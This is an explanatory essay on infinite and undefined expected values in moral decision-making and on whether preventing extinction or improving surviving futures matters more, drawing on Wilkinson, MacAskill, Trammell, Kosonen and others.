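If a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes and value has no limit, its expected value can be infinite or fail to exist. Defining "value" more precisely won't prevent this, because it can happen even when every outcome has an exact, finite value.

### Infinite averages

The best-known example goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern version, the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins a prize worth $2^n$ if that takes $n$ tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* writes out the expected value:

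$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

No prize is infinite, and the player has a three-in-four chance of winning 4 or less, yet the sum passes every finite number.

The formula can't rank one prospect above another when both have infinite expected value. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, so it is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected value. If survival led to a future like the St Petersburg game, an 80% chance of survival and a 1% chance would both have infinite expected value, so the formula wouldn't rank the 80% chance higher.

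In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) blame the player's preferences rather than the idea of infinite utility. A player who follows the formula values her ticket above every prize she could win with it, so whatever she won, she would pay to swap the prize for a new ticket. Since she can foresee this, she would do better to pay a smaller sum not to learn what she had won.

### No average at all

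The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004), also runs until the coin lands heads. If that takes an odd number of tosses, the player wins $2^n/n$, and if it takes an even number, she loses that amount. The possible results are 2, −2, 8/3, −4, 32/5 and so on. Multiplying each by its probability gives

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} - \dots$$

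In this order the terms add up to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If we take two negative terms after each positive one, the same terms add up to half as much:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots \approx 0.35$$

The positive terms add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so we can get any total by choosing the order in which we add the terms. Nover and Hájek imagine writing each possible result on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game is still the same, so the order can't determine what the game is worth.

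The Cauchy distribution has the same defect, although its outcomes form a continuous range. Its probability density is

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{\pi(1 + v^2)}$$

which looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on 0, except that extreme values are much more likely. Values from 0 to 1 contribute 0.11 to the average, those from 1 to 2 contribute 0.15, and each later band is twice as wide as the one before:

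$$0.11 + 0.15 + 0.19 + 0.21 + 0.22 + 0.22 + \dots = \infty$$

The negative values contribute the same series with minus signs. Whether the two halves cancel depends on how we extend the range. If we count everything from $-L$ to $L$ and let $L$ grow, the total is 0, but if we count from $-L$ to $2L$, it approaches 0.22.

The theorem that defined value by choices between gambles doesn't rule out these games, because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that someone can satisfy all the theorem's axioms with an unbounded value function, but that some gambles with infinitely many outcomes will then have no expected value.

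### Is our future like one of these games?

Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) argues that the problem affects every real decision. The argument needs three assumptions, all of which Bostrom's multiplication also uses. *Impartiality* means that a life's value doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it. *Additivity* means that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its total value is at least as great. *Risk neutrality* here means that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected total.

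The simplest version of the argument is that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game for moral stakes. Even a tiny chance of this is enough, because a billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. But Wilkinson doesn't think we must give it any chance. We may know that such a game is physically impossible. And ruling out a whole distribution need not be overconfident, even if ruling out any particular outcome would be.

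His main argument uses a model of the distant future, beyond the point where our evidence tells us anything specific. In it, life has spread to many separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect each other. Each year, every cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another. No single disaster can destroy them all, so life could last for an extremely long time. Total value is the sum of the clusters' lifetimes in years, times the average value of a cluster-year, which might be positive or negative.

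Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants:

$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|\sqrt{|v|}}$$

At the extremes, a total a hundred times as large is only about a tenth as likely, so larger totals contribute more and more to the average. Because this happens on both the positive and the negative side, the expected value does not exist.

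The link between the model and the game is weaker than Wilkinson suggests. He assumes that clusters found new ones at least as fast as they die out, but his exact formula has such heavy tails only if the two rates are equal. If clusters die out faster than they found new ones, the expected number of cluster-years is finite. If they found new ones faster, they may never die out, and the total may be infinite, a possibility he sets aside. Exactly equal rates seem too special a case to be given any probability.

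The argument can still work if the rates are uncertain. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by 1% a year, each initial cluster leads to 100 cluster-years on average. If the gap is 0.01%, it leads to 10,000. If every gap between 0 and 1% is equally likely, gaps between 0.5% and 1% are twice as likely as gaps between 0.25% and 0.5%, but lead to half as many cluster-years. Each further halving therefore adds the same amount to the average, as each toss does in the St Petersburg game, so the average is infinite. If the clusters might be either good or bad, the average again has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part.

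Wilkinson accepts that growth may not be able to go on forever, and that some exotic physical event could destroy every cluster at once. But Wilkinson says we don't know that either is true, and that any remaining chance of the Aquila game is enough to leave the expected value undefined. Expecting mostly good lives doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the distribution lopsided without making the extreme totals rare enough.

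The argument depends on whether we may give the whole family of models a probability of zero. Wilkinson allowed this for the Pasadena game, and someone could do the same here, accepting that the future might exceed any given total but insisting that very large totals become unlikely quickly enough for the expected value to exist. The cluster model is harder to dismiss, since it extrapolates from real cosmology. But we have no evidence of how fast the probabilities fall at totals trillions of times larger than anything we can predict.

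### Choosing a breakfast cereal

If Wilkinson is right about the probabilities, expected value can't rank even identical prospects as equally good. His example is a choice between Sugar Puffs and Frosties by someone with no reason to think that either will affect the distant future. The two prospects are identical, but neither has an expected value to compare. For the same reason, expected value can't rank saving a child's life today above doing nothing.

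A natural solution is to compare options by their differences. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed this for the Petrograd game, which beats the St Petersburg game by exactly 1 whatever happens. The expected difference is therefore 1, even though both averages are infinite. A later version ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at each percentile, median with median and so on. The cereals then differ by 0 at every percentile, and saving the child adds the same amount at each one.

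This method keeps all three of Wilkinson's assumptions and gives up only the idea that each option has a value of its own. But it fails when a choice changes the chance of survival, because the difference between an 81% chance and an 80% chance of an Aquila game is itself undefined. The method therefore can't support the case for reducing extinction risk.

Kenny Easwaran suggested a different extension, which values a game at the amount its average payoff would almost certainly approach over enough plays. This gives the Pasadena game a value of 0.69. But the average payoff from a million plays of the Cauchy game is as widely spread as the payoff from a single play, and the average for the Aquila game doesn't converge either, so this method can't rank any of Wilkinson's cases.

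### Wilkinson's extension

Wilkinson's solution starts with the same line of outcomes from worst to best. Let $v_A(P)$ be the value that option $A$ reaches a fraction $P$ of the way along, so that $v_A(0.5)$ is its median. If the option has an expected value, it equals the area under this curve from 0 to 1. If it has none, we can leave out a slice of probability $\varepsilon$ at each end and take the limit of the remaining area as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0. Wilkinson calls this limit the option's invariant value. It is 0 for the Cauchy and Aquila games, because their two halves cancel for every $\varepsilon$. For the Pasadena game it is 0.69 whatever order the cards are in, because the method always sorts the outcomes by value.

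To compare any two options, he applies the same procedure to the difference between their curves. Option $A$ is at least as good as option $B$ if

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \int_{\varepsilon}^{1-\varepsilon} \left( v_A(P) - v_B(P) \right) dP \ge 0$$

Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a good future and a 40% chance of leading to a bad one. If the future is good, the chance that its value exceeds $x$ is $1/\sqrt{x}$ for any $x$ above 1. If it is bad, the chance that its value is below $-x$ is also $1/\sqrt{x}$. Extinction is worth 0. The table compares an 81% chance of survival with an 80% chance.

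| Slice left out at each end | Advantage of the 81% chance |
|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.32 |
| One in ten thousand | 32 |
| One in a million | 3,220 |
| One in a billion | 3.2 million |

The advantage grows without limit, so the higher chance of survival is better. Unlike the comparison by differences, Wilkinson's rule gives an answer in all five kinds of choice he tests it on.

| Choice | Comparing differences | Wilkinson's rule |
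|---|---|---|
| Two cereals with the same prospects | Equally good | Equally good |
| Saving a life today or doing nothing | Saving is better | Saving is better |
| Making future lives more likely to be good | Better | Better |
| Reducing extinction risk | No answer | Better if the future is more likely to be good than bad |
| Several of these effects at once | No general answer | An answer in every case |

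### What the extension costs

The rule makes some benefits infinitely more important than others. Suppose the policy with the 80% chance of survival would also bring a guaranteed benefit worth 1,000 units to people alive today. With that benefit added to the table above, the policy would look better when the slices are one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but worse when they are one in a million. If the benefit were a trillion units, the reversal would still happen, but at smaller slices. It would also happen if the other policy raised the chance of survival by only a billionth of a percentage point. Wilkinson's 2022 working paper presented this as support for an even stronger form of longtermism, the view that the best options are often those that most improve the far future. The 2026 version is more cautious and calls the result "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive".

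Wilkinson's rule also makes the case for reducing extinction risk depend on whether the future is more likely to be good or bad. If good and bad futures are equally likely and otherwise symmetrical, reducing extinction risk makes no difference to value. If the chance of a good future is 49.9%, reducing the risk is worse than any finite harm. So the rule preserves the case for reducing extinction risk only for someone who is confident that a very small imbalance favours good futures.

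The extension gives up independence, the axiom about mixing two prospects with a third. Suppose policy A gives a 60% chance of the good future from the example above and a 40% chance of the bad one. Policy B gives a 50% chance of the good future, a 20% chance of the bad one and a 30% chance of extinction. With these distributions, the rule in effect squares the chance of the good future and subtracts the square of the chance of the bad one. A scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 and B scores 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so B is better.

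Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy goes ahead or humanity gets a good future for certain. Policy A then gives an 80% chance of a good future and a 20% chance of a bad one, and scores 0.60. Policy B gives 75% and 10%, and scores about 0.55. A is now better, although the coin toss added the same chance of a good future to both. Wilkinson replies that, by results he has proved elsewhere, any theory that keeps independence must give up some other very plausible principle. That may be true, but losing independence is serious because the method of defining value by choices between gambles relied on it.

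The method also needs a reason for making the slices at the two ends equal. If we left out half as much at the top as at the bottom, the Cauchy game would be worth 0.22 instead of 0. Wilkinson answers that only equal slices make every symmetrical prospect worth its midpoint. This is a good reason to prefer them, at least for anyone who already shares the intuition that such prospects are worth their midpoints.

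### Limiting value

If value has fixed upper and lower limits, every prospect has a finite expected value. Limiting value this way can keep impartiality and the ranking of outcomes by their totals, but it gives up risk neutrality about those totals.

The expected value can still fail to exist if value rises more slowly but without limit. The eighteenth-century mathematician Gabriel Cramer took the square root of the prizes, which turns the St Petersburg series into 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 and so on, with a total of about 2.4. But if the prizes are $4^n$ instead of $2^n$, their square roots are $2^n$ and the sum is infinite again. The square root that Wilkinson suggests for the Aquila game also fails, because a hundredfold increase in the total makes its square root ten times as large and its probability ten times smaller, so the contributions never shrink. A cube root works for that game but would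 fail for a distribution with heavy enough tails.

A result about idealised AI agents supports the case for a limit without any assumptions about cosmology. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce and that fits its observations. These probabilities must stay above some positive level that a computer could calculate. He proved that for an agent with a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded. A short program can output an enormous number, and as we go through the list of programs, the largest outputs grow faster than any computable rate at which the probabilities could shrink. If utility is unbounded, infinitely many terms in the sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum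 doesn't converge.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the argument to an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment. He noted that one could instead consider fewer environments or use a utility function that no program can compute. The theorem also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. It therefore doesn't apply directly to moral value, because the value of the future depends on how people's lives actually go.

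If value has a limit, the case for reducing extinction risk can still hold, but it depends on where value levels off. If $x$ lives have a value of $x/(x+h)$, value reaches half its limit at $h$ lives. In the earlier choice between a $10^{-8}$ chance of $10^{16}$ lives and a million lives for certain, the certain million is about a thousand times better when $h$ is $10^{11}$, the two are roughly equal when $h$ is $10^{14}$, and the gamble is about fifty times better when $h$ is $10^{16}$.

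### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1777, the naturalist Buffon argued that we should ignore any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because that is roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men don't worry about it. This rule counts only the first 13 tosses of each game, which gives the St Petersburg game a value of 13 units and the Pasadena game a value of about 0.73. The rule keeps impartiality and additivity but gives up risk neutrality, since it no longer weights every outcome by its probability.

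The obvious flaw in Buffon's version is that the results depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $8 \times 10^{67}$, so we would have to ignore all of them. Similarly, the chance that a pandemic causes extinction on a particular day may be negligible even when the chance over the century is not.

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) considers a better version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. This amounts to stopping Wilkinson's procedure at some fixed $\varepsilon$ instead of shrinking it to zero. Extinction still counts, because there are substantial chances of both better and worse outcomes. But the result depends heavily on the size of the cut. In the earlier example, the extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.32 with a cut of one in a hundred and 3,220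 with a cut of one in a million. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen grants that someone who follows this rule could end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

Kosonen argues that the case for reducing existential risk survives even without space settlement or digital minds. According to an online *Summary* of her paper, $10,000 could save 2.5 lives through a malaria charity or reduce the risk of extinction from AI by 1 in 10 billion. If 11 billion people at a time live for 80 years each and humanity lasts another 87,000 years, there will be 12 trillion future people, and the reduction in risk saves 1,200 lives in expectation. Spending the same money on preventing pandemics reduces extinction risk by only 1 in 50 trillion, which saves 0.24 lives in expectation if humanity lasts 87,000 years, but about 2.8 if it lasts a million.

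A donor might instead ignore the 1 in 10 billion chance that her money makes any difference. Kosonen compares this with a case where an asteroid is approaching and many people can each launch a cheap defence that is very unlikely to work. If everyone ignored the small chance that their own defence would succeed, nobody would launch one, even though launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen therefore thinks donors should consider what they can achieve together, and conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore even a probability ten times that size.

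One reader of the summary also asked why someone who cares only about outcomes should consider the group's chance of success when she controls only her own donation. This objection is strong against a rule that ignores small differences between options. It is weaker against a rule that cuts off the best and worst outcomes, because that rule trims each option separately before comparing them. Under the second rule, a 1-in-10-billion reduction in the risk of extinction still counts in proportion to its size.

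## Is it better to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive?

Lowering the risk of extinction is worth more if the future it protects is good, but a better future also leaves less to gain from improving it. The choice between the two therefore depends heavily on how good the future would be if humanity avoided disaster but made no special effort to bring about the best outcome.

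### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell reduce the choice to two numbers. $S$, for surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. $F$, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

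They first set aside everything that happens before 2100, because they assume that nearly all value comes later. The expected value of the rest is the chance of surviving times the value given survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value given catastrophe. The second part is roughly zero, since they define a catastrophe as something that practically guarantees a future within a tenth of a percentage point of extinction on the scale. They also assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies the value of every option equally and drops out. This leaves

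$$EV \approx S \times F$$

Suppose $S$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.1, values that MacAskill calls close to his own views in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). The expected value is their product, 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as feasible, while leaving the risk at 20%, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising $F$ from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

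The ratio between the two shortfalls is

$$\frac{S(1 - F)}{F(1 - S)}$$

which equals 1 when $S$ and $F$ are the same. The table keeps the chance of surviving at 0.8 and changes only the value of the surviving future.

| Value given survival ($F$) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making the future as good as feasible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
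| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

If the probability of survival, $S$, is 0.8 and the value of an ordinary future in which we survive, $F$, is 0.9, removing the risk does more than twice as much good as perfecting the future. No improvement in flourishing could match it, because $F$ would have to rise to 1.125 and its maximum is 1. MacAskill and Trammell use values that favour flourishing. Their estimates of the ratio of the gain from perfecting the future to the gain from removing the risk range from 1.9 (with $S$ at 0.65 and $F$ at 0.5) to 9,801 (with $S$ at 0.99 and $F$ at 0.01), and their own guess is around 100.

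Nobody can solve either problem completely, so a donor needs to compare smaller steps. Suppose a sum of money would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. If $F$ is 0.1, spending the money on flourishing is better as long as it would raise $F$ above 0.10125. If $F$ is 0.9, the money would have to raise $F$ above 0.91125, an increase nine times as large.

### Why an ordinary future might score so low

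A future that avoids every catastrophe could still score only 0.1. If value is linear, a civilisation could miss most of the possible value just by settling few of the stars within reach. In the Forethought essay that introduced common-sense utopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a reason that doesn't depend on size. Most societies since the invention of farming have had slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. A rich future society could make similar mistakes. If it treated conscious computer programs as property, huge numbers of them might live much worse lives than they could have. If it gave them votes, their fast-growing population might soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on moral views that prize distinctively human values.

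They show how much a few such mistakes could matter by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth $(1/2)^5$, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. So the average future is about a fifteenth as good as one where nearly everything goes right.

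The result depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. As *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out, with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth so little that work on flourishing would be astronomically more important than work on survival, even if work on flourishing hardly ever succeeded. The assumption of independence also seems too pessimistic, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better decisions about other things. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and one at the 99.9th percentile would be worth almost 1. That average is higher than a fifteenth, but still far below 0.9. It is low mostly because the factors are multiplied, so someone who thinks great art and friendship can partly make up for injustice should expect a higher score.

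The factors also can't be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. MacAskill and Trammell assume that $F$ is positive. If it were −0.05, each extra percentage point of survival probability would make things worse, while raising $F$ would still be good. So this objection counts against relying on the figure of 36, but it gives no reason to prefer work on survival.

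### Which worlds need saving

Multiplying $S$ by $F$ can overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a world that needs saving may not be average. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Value of the future given survival |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 0.19 |
| Badly run world | 38% | 0.01 |
| Average | 20% | 0.10 |

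Suppose we learn that our efforts have prevented a catastrophe. Since 38 out of every 40 such catastrophes occur in the badly run world, there is a 95% chance that we live in it. The future we saved therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019. Removing all the risk is worth 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038, about a fifth of the 0.02 calculated earlier.

The correlation could run the other way. If AI needs very little computing power, it may advance too quickly for anyone to control, which would raise the risk. But each computer could then support more happy minds, so the future would be worth more if we survived. MacAskill and Trammell think that the first effect is probably stronger, but accept that this is debatable. Their example links bad government very closely to a bad future. A factor of five seems too large for a real case, since a society that nearly destroys itself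 might learn from the experience.

Human survival could also add less value if another species might build a civilisation after us. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually do so if only humans died out. If they are right, a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would leave much of the future's expected value intact, whereas a disaster that sterilised the planet would not.

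### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk, we should raise $S$ and ignore $F$. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi test the rule by splitting the good an action does into two parts.

Let $P_b$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and $K_b$ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities if we take action $x$. With catastrophe at 0, the action changes expected value by $P_x K_x - P_b K_b$. Subtracting and adding $P_x K_b$ gives

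$$P_x K_x - P_b K_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term on the right the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In one example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. Without this government, the probability of survival, $P_b$, is 0.99, and we can set the value of the future if we survive, $K_b$, to 1. With it, the corresponding values are $P_x = 1$ and $K_x = 0.95$.

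| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 − 0.99 | −0.04 |

Under maxipok, we should choose the world government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future. The government would be worth having only if the risk without it were above 5%. Unlike the ratio of 36, this conclusion doesn't depend on how good an ordinary future is. If that future were worth 0.1, the expected value would be 0.095 with the government and 0.099 without it.

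(The split is partly a convention. One could instead multiply the change in risk by the new value of the future, which gives +0.0095 and −0.0495. The total is the same.)

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that maxipok is a heuristic, so calling it false is a category mistake. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, and should be judged by how often it is right compared with alternative rules. This seems a fair defence against a single invented case. MacAskill and Assadi do test a stronger version, on which any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk, at least in the decisions that matter most for the long term. Still, using maxipok even as a rule of thumb requires some reason to think that trajectory impact is usually small.

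### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom suggested a reason in reply to an earlier critic. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy, and add that no action can move the future out of the two groups. If every future without a catastrophe is worth between 0.95 and 1, the best possible trajectory impact is tiny, and someone who wants to do good should concentrate on reducing the risk of catastrophe.

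They reject the premise and three arguments for it. One is based on bounded value, which could make nearly every surviving future close to the best. The others concern moral convergence and the best uses of resources.

The argument from convergence is that any sufficiently good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. On this view, a civilisation that reached 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi respond with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want them to change his mind.

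People may devote a larger share of their resources to doing good as they get richer, because their selfish wants usually level off while their wish to do good may not. Suppose someone's utility is $\ln x + 0.001y$, where $x$ is what she spends on herself and $y$ is what she spends on doing good. She spends everything on herself until $x$ reaches 1,000, and everything after that on doing good. If she has a million units, she spends 99.9% of them on doing good, even though it has little weight in her utility function. If most people in a rich future were like her, they would devote nearly all their resources to doing good.

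But selfish wants don't always level off. Someone might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, and if everyone wants to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Wealth also doesn't improve people's ideals, so those who spend their fortunes on moral aims may be wrong about what is good and fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

The argument from the best uses of resources is that one way of using matter and energy may be a thousand times as valuable as almost any other. If the best thing to create were intense happiness, for example, a future that produced it as efficiently as possible would be superb, and every other future would be nearly worthless by comparison. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't by itself show that valuable ones are unlikely to be produced, just as car factories reliably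 produce cars even though most possible arrangements of metal are not cars.

Some people describe experiences of extraordinary value. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

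As a test, MacAskill and Assadi ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. People who prefer the guarantee seem not to believe that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as anything they have known. But they may be unable to imagine it, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

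Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than other uses, the future could still be worth anything from 0 to 1, because different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose groups that pursue the best use control 30% of all resources and everyone else produces nothing of value, so the future is worth 0.3. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising those groups' share to 31% would do as much good as cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to about 17.3%.

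One could reply that if thousands of groups divide space between them, their differences will average out, and every future in which we survive will be worth about the same. We could then gain little except by preventing extinction. This averaging is plausible if the groups' values are independent, but less so if they all inherit laws and moral beliefs from the same period on Earth.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

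If a society with the wrong values would lose nearly everything worth having, then preventing such a society reduces existential risk. Cotton-Barratt uses this to defend a weaker premise than Dichotomy. He thinks most of the permanent changes we could make that lead away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had, so most of them would count as existential catastrophes.

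Whether work counts as reducing existential risk can depend on how the risk is defined. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 70% chance of a mediocre future worth 0.05 and a 10% chance of a good one worth 0.45. With MacAskill and Trammell's definition, existential risk is 20% and $F$, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 0.1. The shortfall in flourishing is then 36 times the shortfall from extinction. If a catastrophe is instead anything that loses more than 90% of the best feasible value, existential risk is 90%. Turning mediocre futures into good ones now counts as reducing existential risk, although the work and its benefits are the same.

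Greaves instead measures the loss against the expected value of the future. Because that value is already low here, at 0.08, an event that guaranteed the mediocre future would reduce it by only 0.03, or 37.5% of what extinction would lose. On this measure, such an event isn't an existential catastrophe, whether "a large fraction" means 50% or 90%.

But in the world-government case, the 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions, and it still outweighs a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on anything that would change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A strict follower of maxipok would ignore any loss above that threshold that wasn't drastic, however easy it was to fix.

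### Can anyone improve the distant future on purpose?

The conclusion depends on the 5% loss being permanent. If there were less than a 20% chance that it would last, and a temporary loss hardly mattered, the world government would be better after all, because the expected loss would be less than 1% (0.2 × 5%). Extinction is certainly permanent, but constitutions and moral beliefs rarely last more than a few centuries.

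MacAskill and Assadi expect that extinction will no longer be the only event with lasting effects. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, store backups and compare its goals with the originals, so its goals need not drift as those of human institutions do. Star systems may also be so far apart that their first owners could defend them indefinitely. They think a lasting change of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. They add that if only extinction does have lasting effects, we should protect civilisation in any form, including one run by AI systems that had killed every human. This would be awkward for many supporters of maxipok, whose top priority is preventing an AI takeover.

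A lasting effect also has to be predictably good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds no evidence in MacAskill's essays that we can predict this. A treaty on space signed now might prevent a better one later, for example, and making people immortal might lead to either wisdom or stagnation. This objection reduces the value of work on flourishing, but perhaps by less than it seems to. Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of raising $F$ by 0.01 and a 40% chance of lowering it by as much. The expected gain is 0.002, a fifth of what it would be if we were certain the reform would help. With $S$ at 0.8 and $F$ at 0.1, that is still worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points. At 50–50 odds the reform would be worth nothing, so the value of such work depends heavily on whether anyone can predict its effects better than chance.

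MacAskill and Trammell give reasons why flourishing may be harder to work on than survival. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but fair rules for space or digital minds probably require international agreement. People also want to avoid dying, whereas many would gain from denying rights to AI systems. And work that takes years to pay off might come too late if AI advances quickly. But they also point out that research on AI takeover seemed hopeless a decade ago, until people founded organisations and worked on smaller versions of the problem. Rules for mining asteroids might similarly set a precedent for rules about the stars.

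They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on than survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the first people to work on it could achieve more. They suggest that these two factors may cancel out. If so, their estimate that the shortfall in flourishing is 100 times the shortfall in survival makes flourishing about 100 times as good a target. But they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as survival. This caution seems right, because all three numbers are guesses and MacAskill calls the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his view.

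### A wonderful world with a score near zero

A future's score measures only where it falls between extinction and the best feasible future, not what it would be like to live there, so everyone in a future worth 0.1 might be happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many low-scoring futures would be wonderful in absolute terms.

The scale can also misclassify common-sense utopia. If value is linear, this world scores only about $10^{-22}$, because it fits around a single star. That is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, so guaranteeing it would count as an existential catastrophe in the two-factor model. Hardly anyone who fears existential catastrophe has in mind a hundred billion free and happy people, although MacAskill and Trammell say their threshold matches how people use the term.

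Someone who accepts that the words are poorly chosen but keeps the arithmetic still commits herself to certain gambles, because the scale defines scores in terms of gambles. If she gives a happy world 0.1, she must prefer an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to having that world for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that, on their view, we should similarly hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who would refuse even a 50–50 gamble has to value the happy world above 0.5. If she expects survival to lead to a world like that, and puts the chance of surviving at 80%, the ratio of 36 falls below 4.

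## What do economists and governments maximise when they weigh catastrophes?

When a transport ministry decides whether to rebuild a dangerous junction, its officials estimate how many deaths the work would prevent, convert them into money at a standard rate, and compare the total with the cost. They don't place the result on a scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Economists have applied the same method to pandemics, nuclear war and AI. For larger trade-offs, such as accepting some risk of extinction in return for much faster growth, they use a social welfare function.

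### The price of a small risk

Suppose people will pay an average of $1,000 each to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. In a country of 330 million, cutting everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000 prevents 33,000 deaths on average, which is worth 33,000 × $10 million = $330 billion.

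Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

This is "value" in the preference sense, which the first section distinguished from moral goodness. It also applies only to small risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than most people earn in a year. Avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay.

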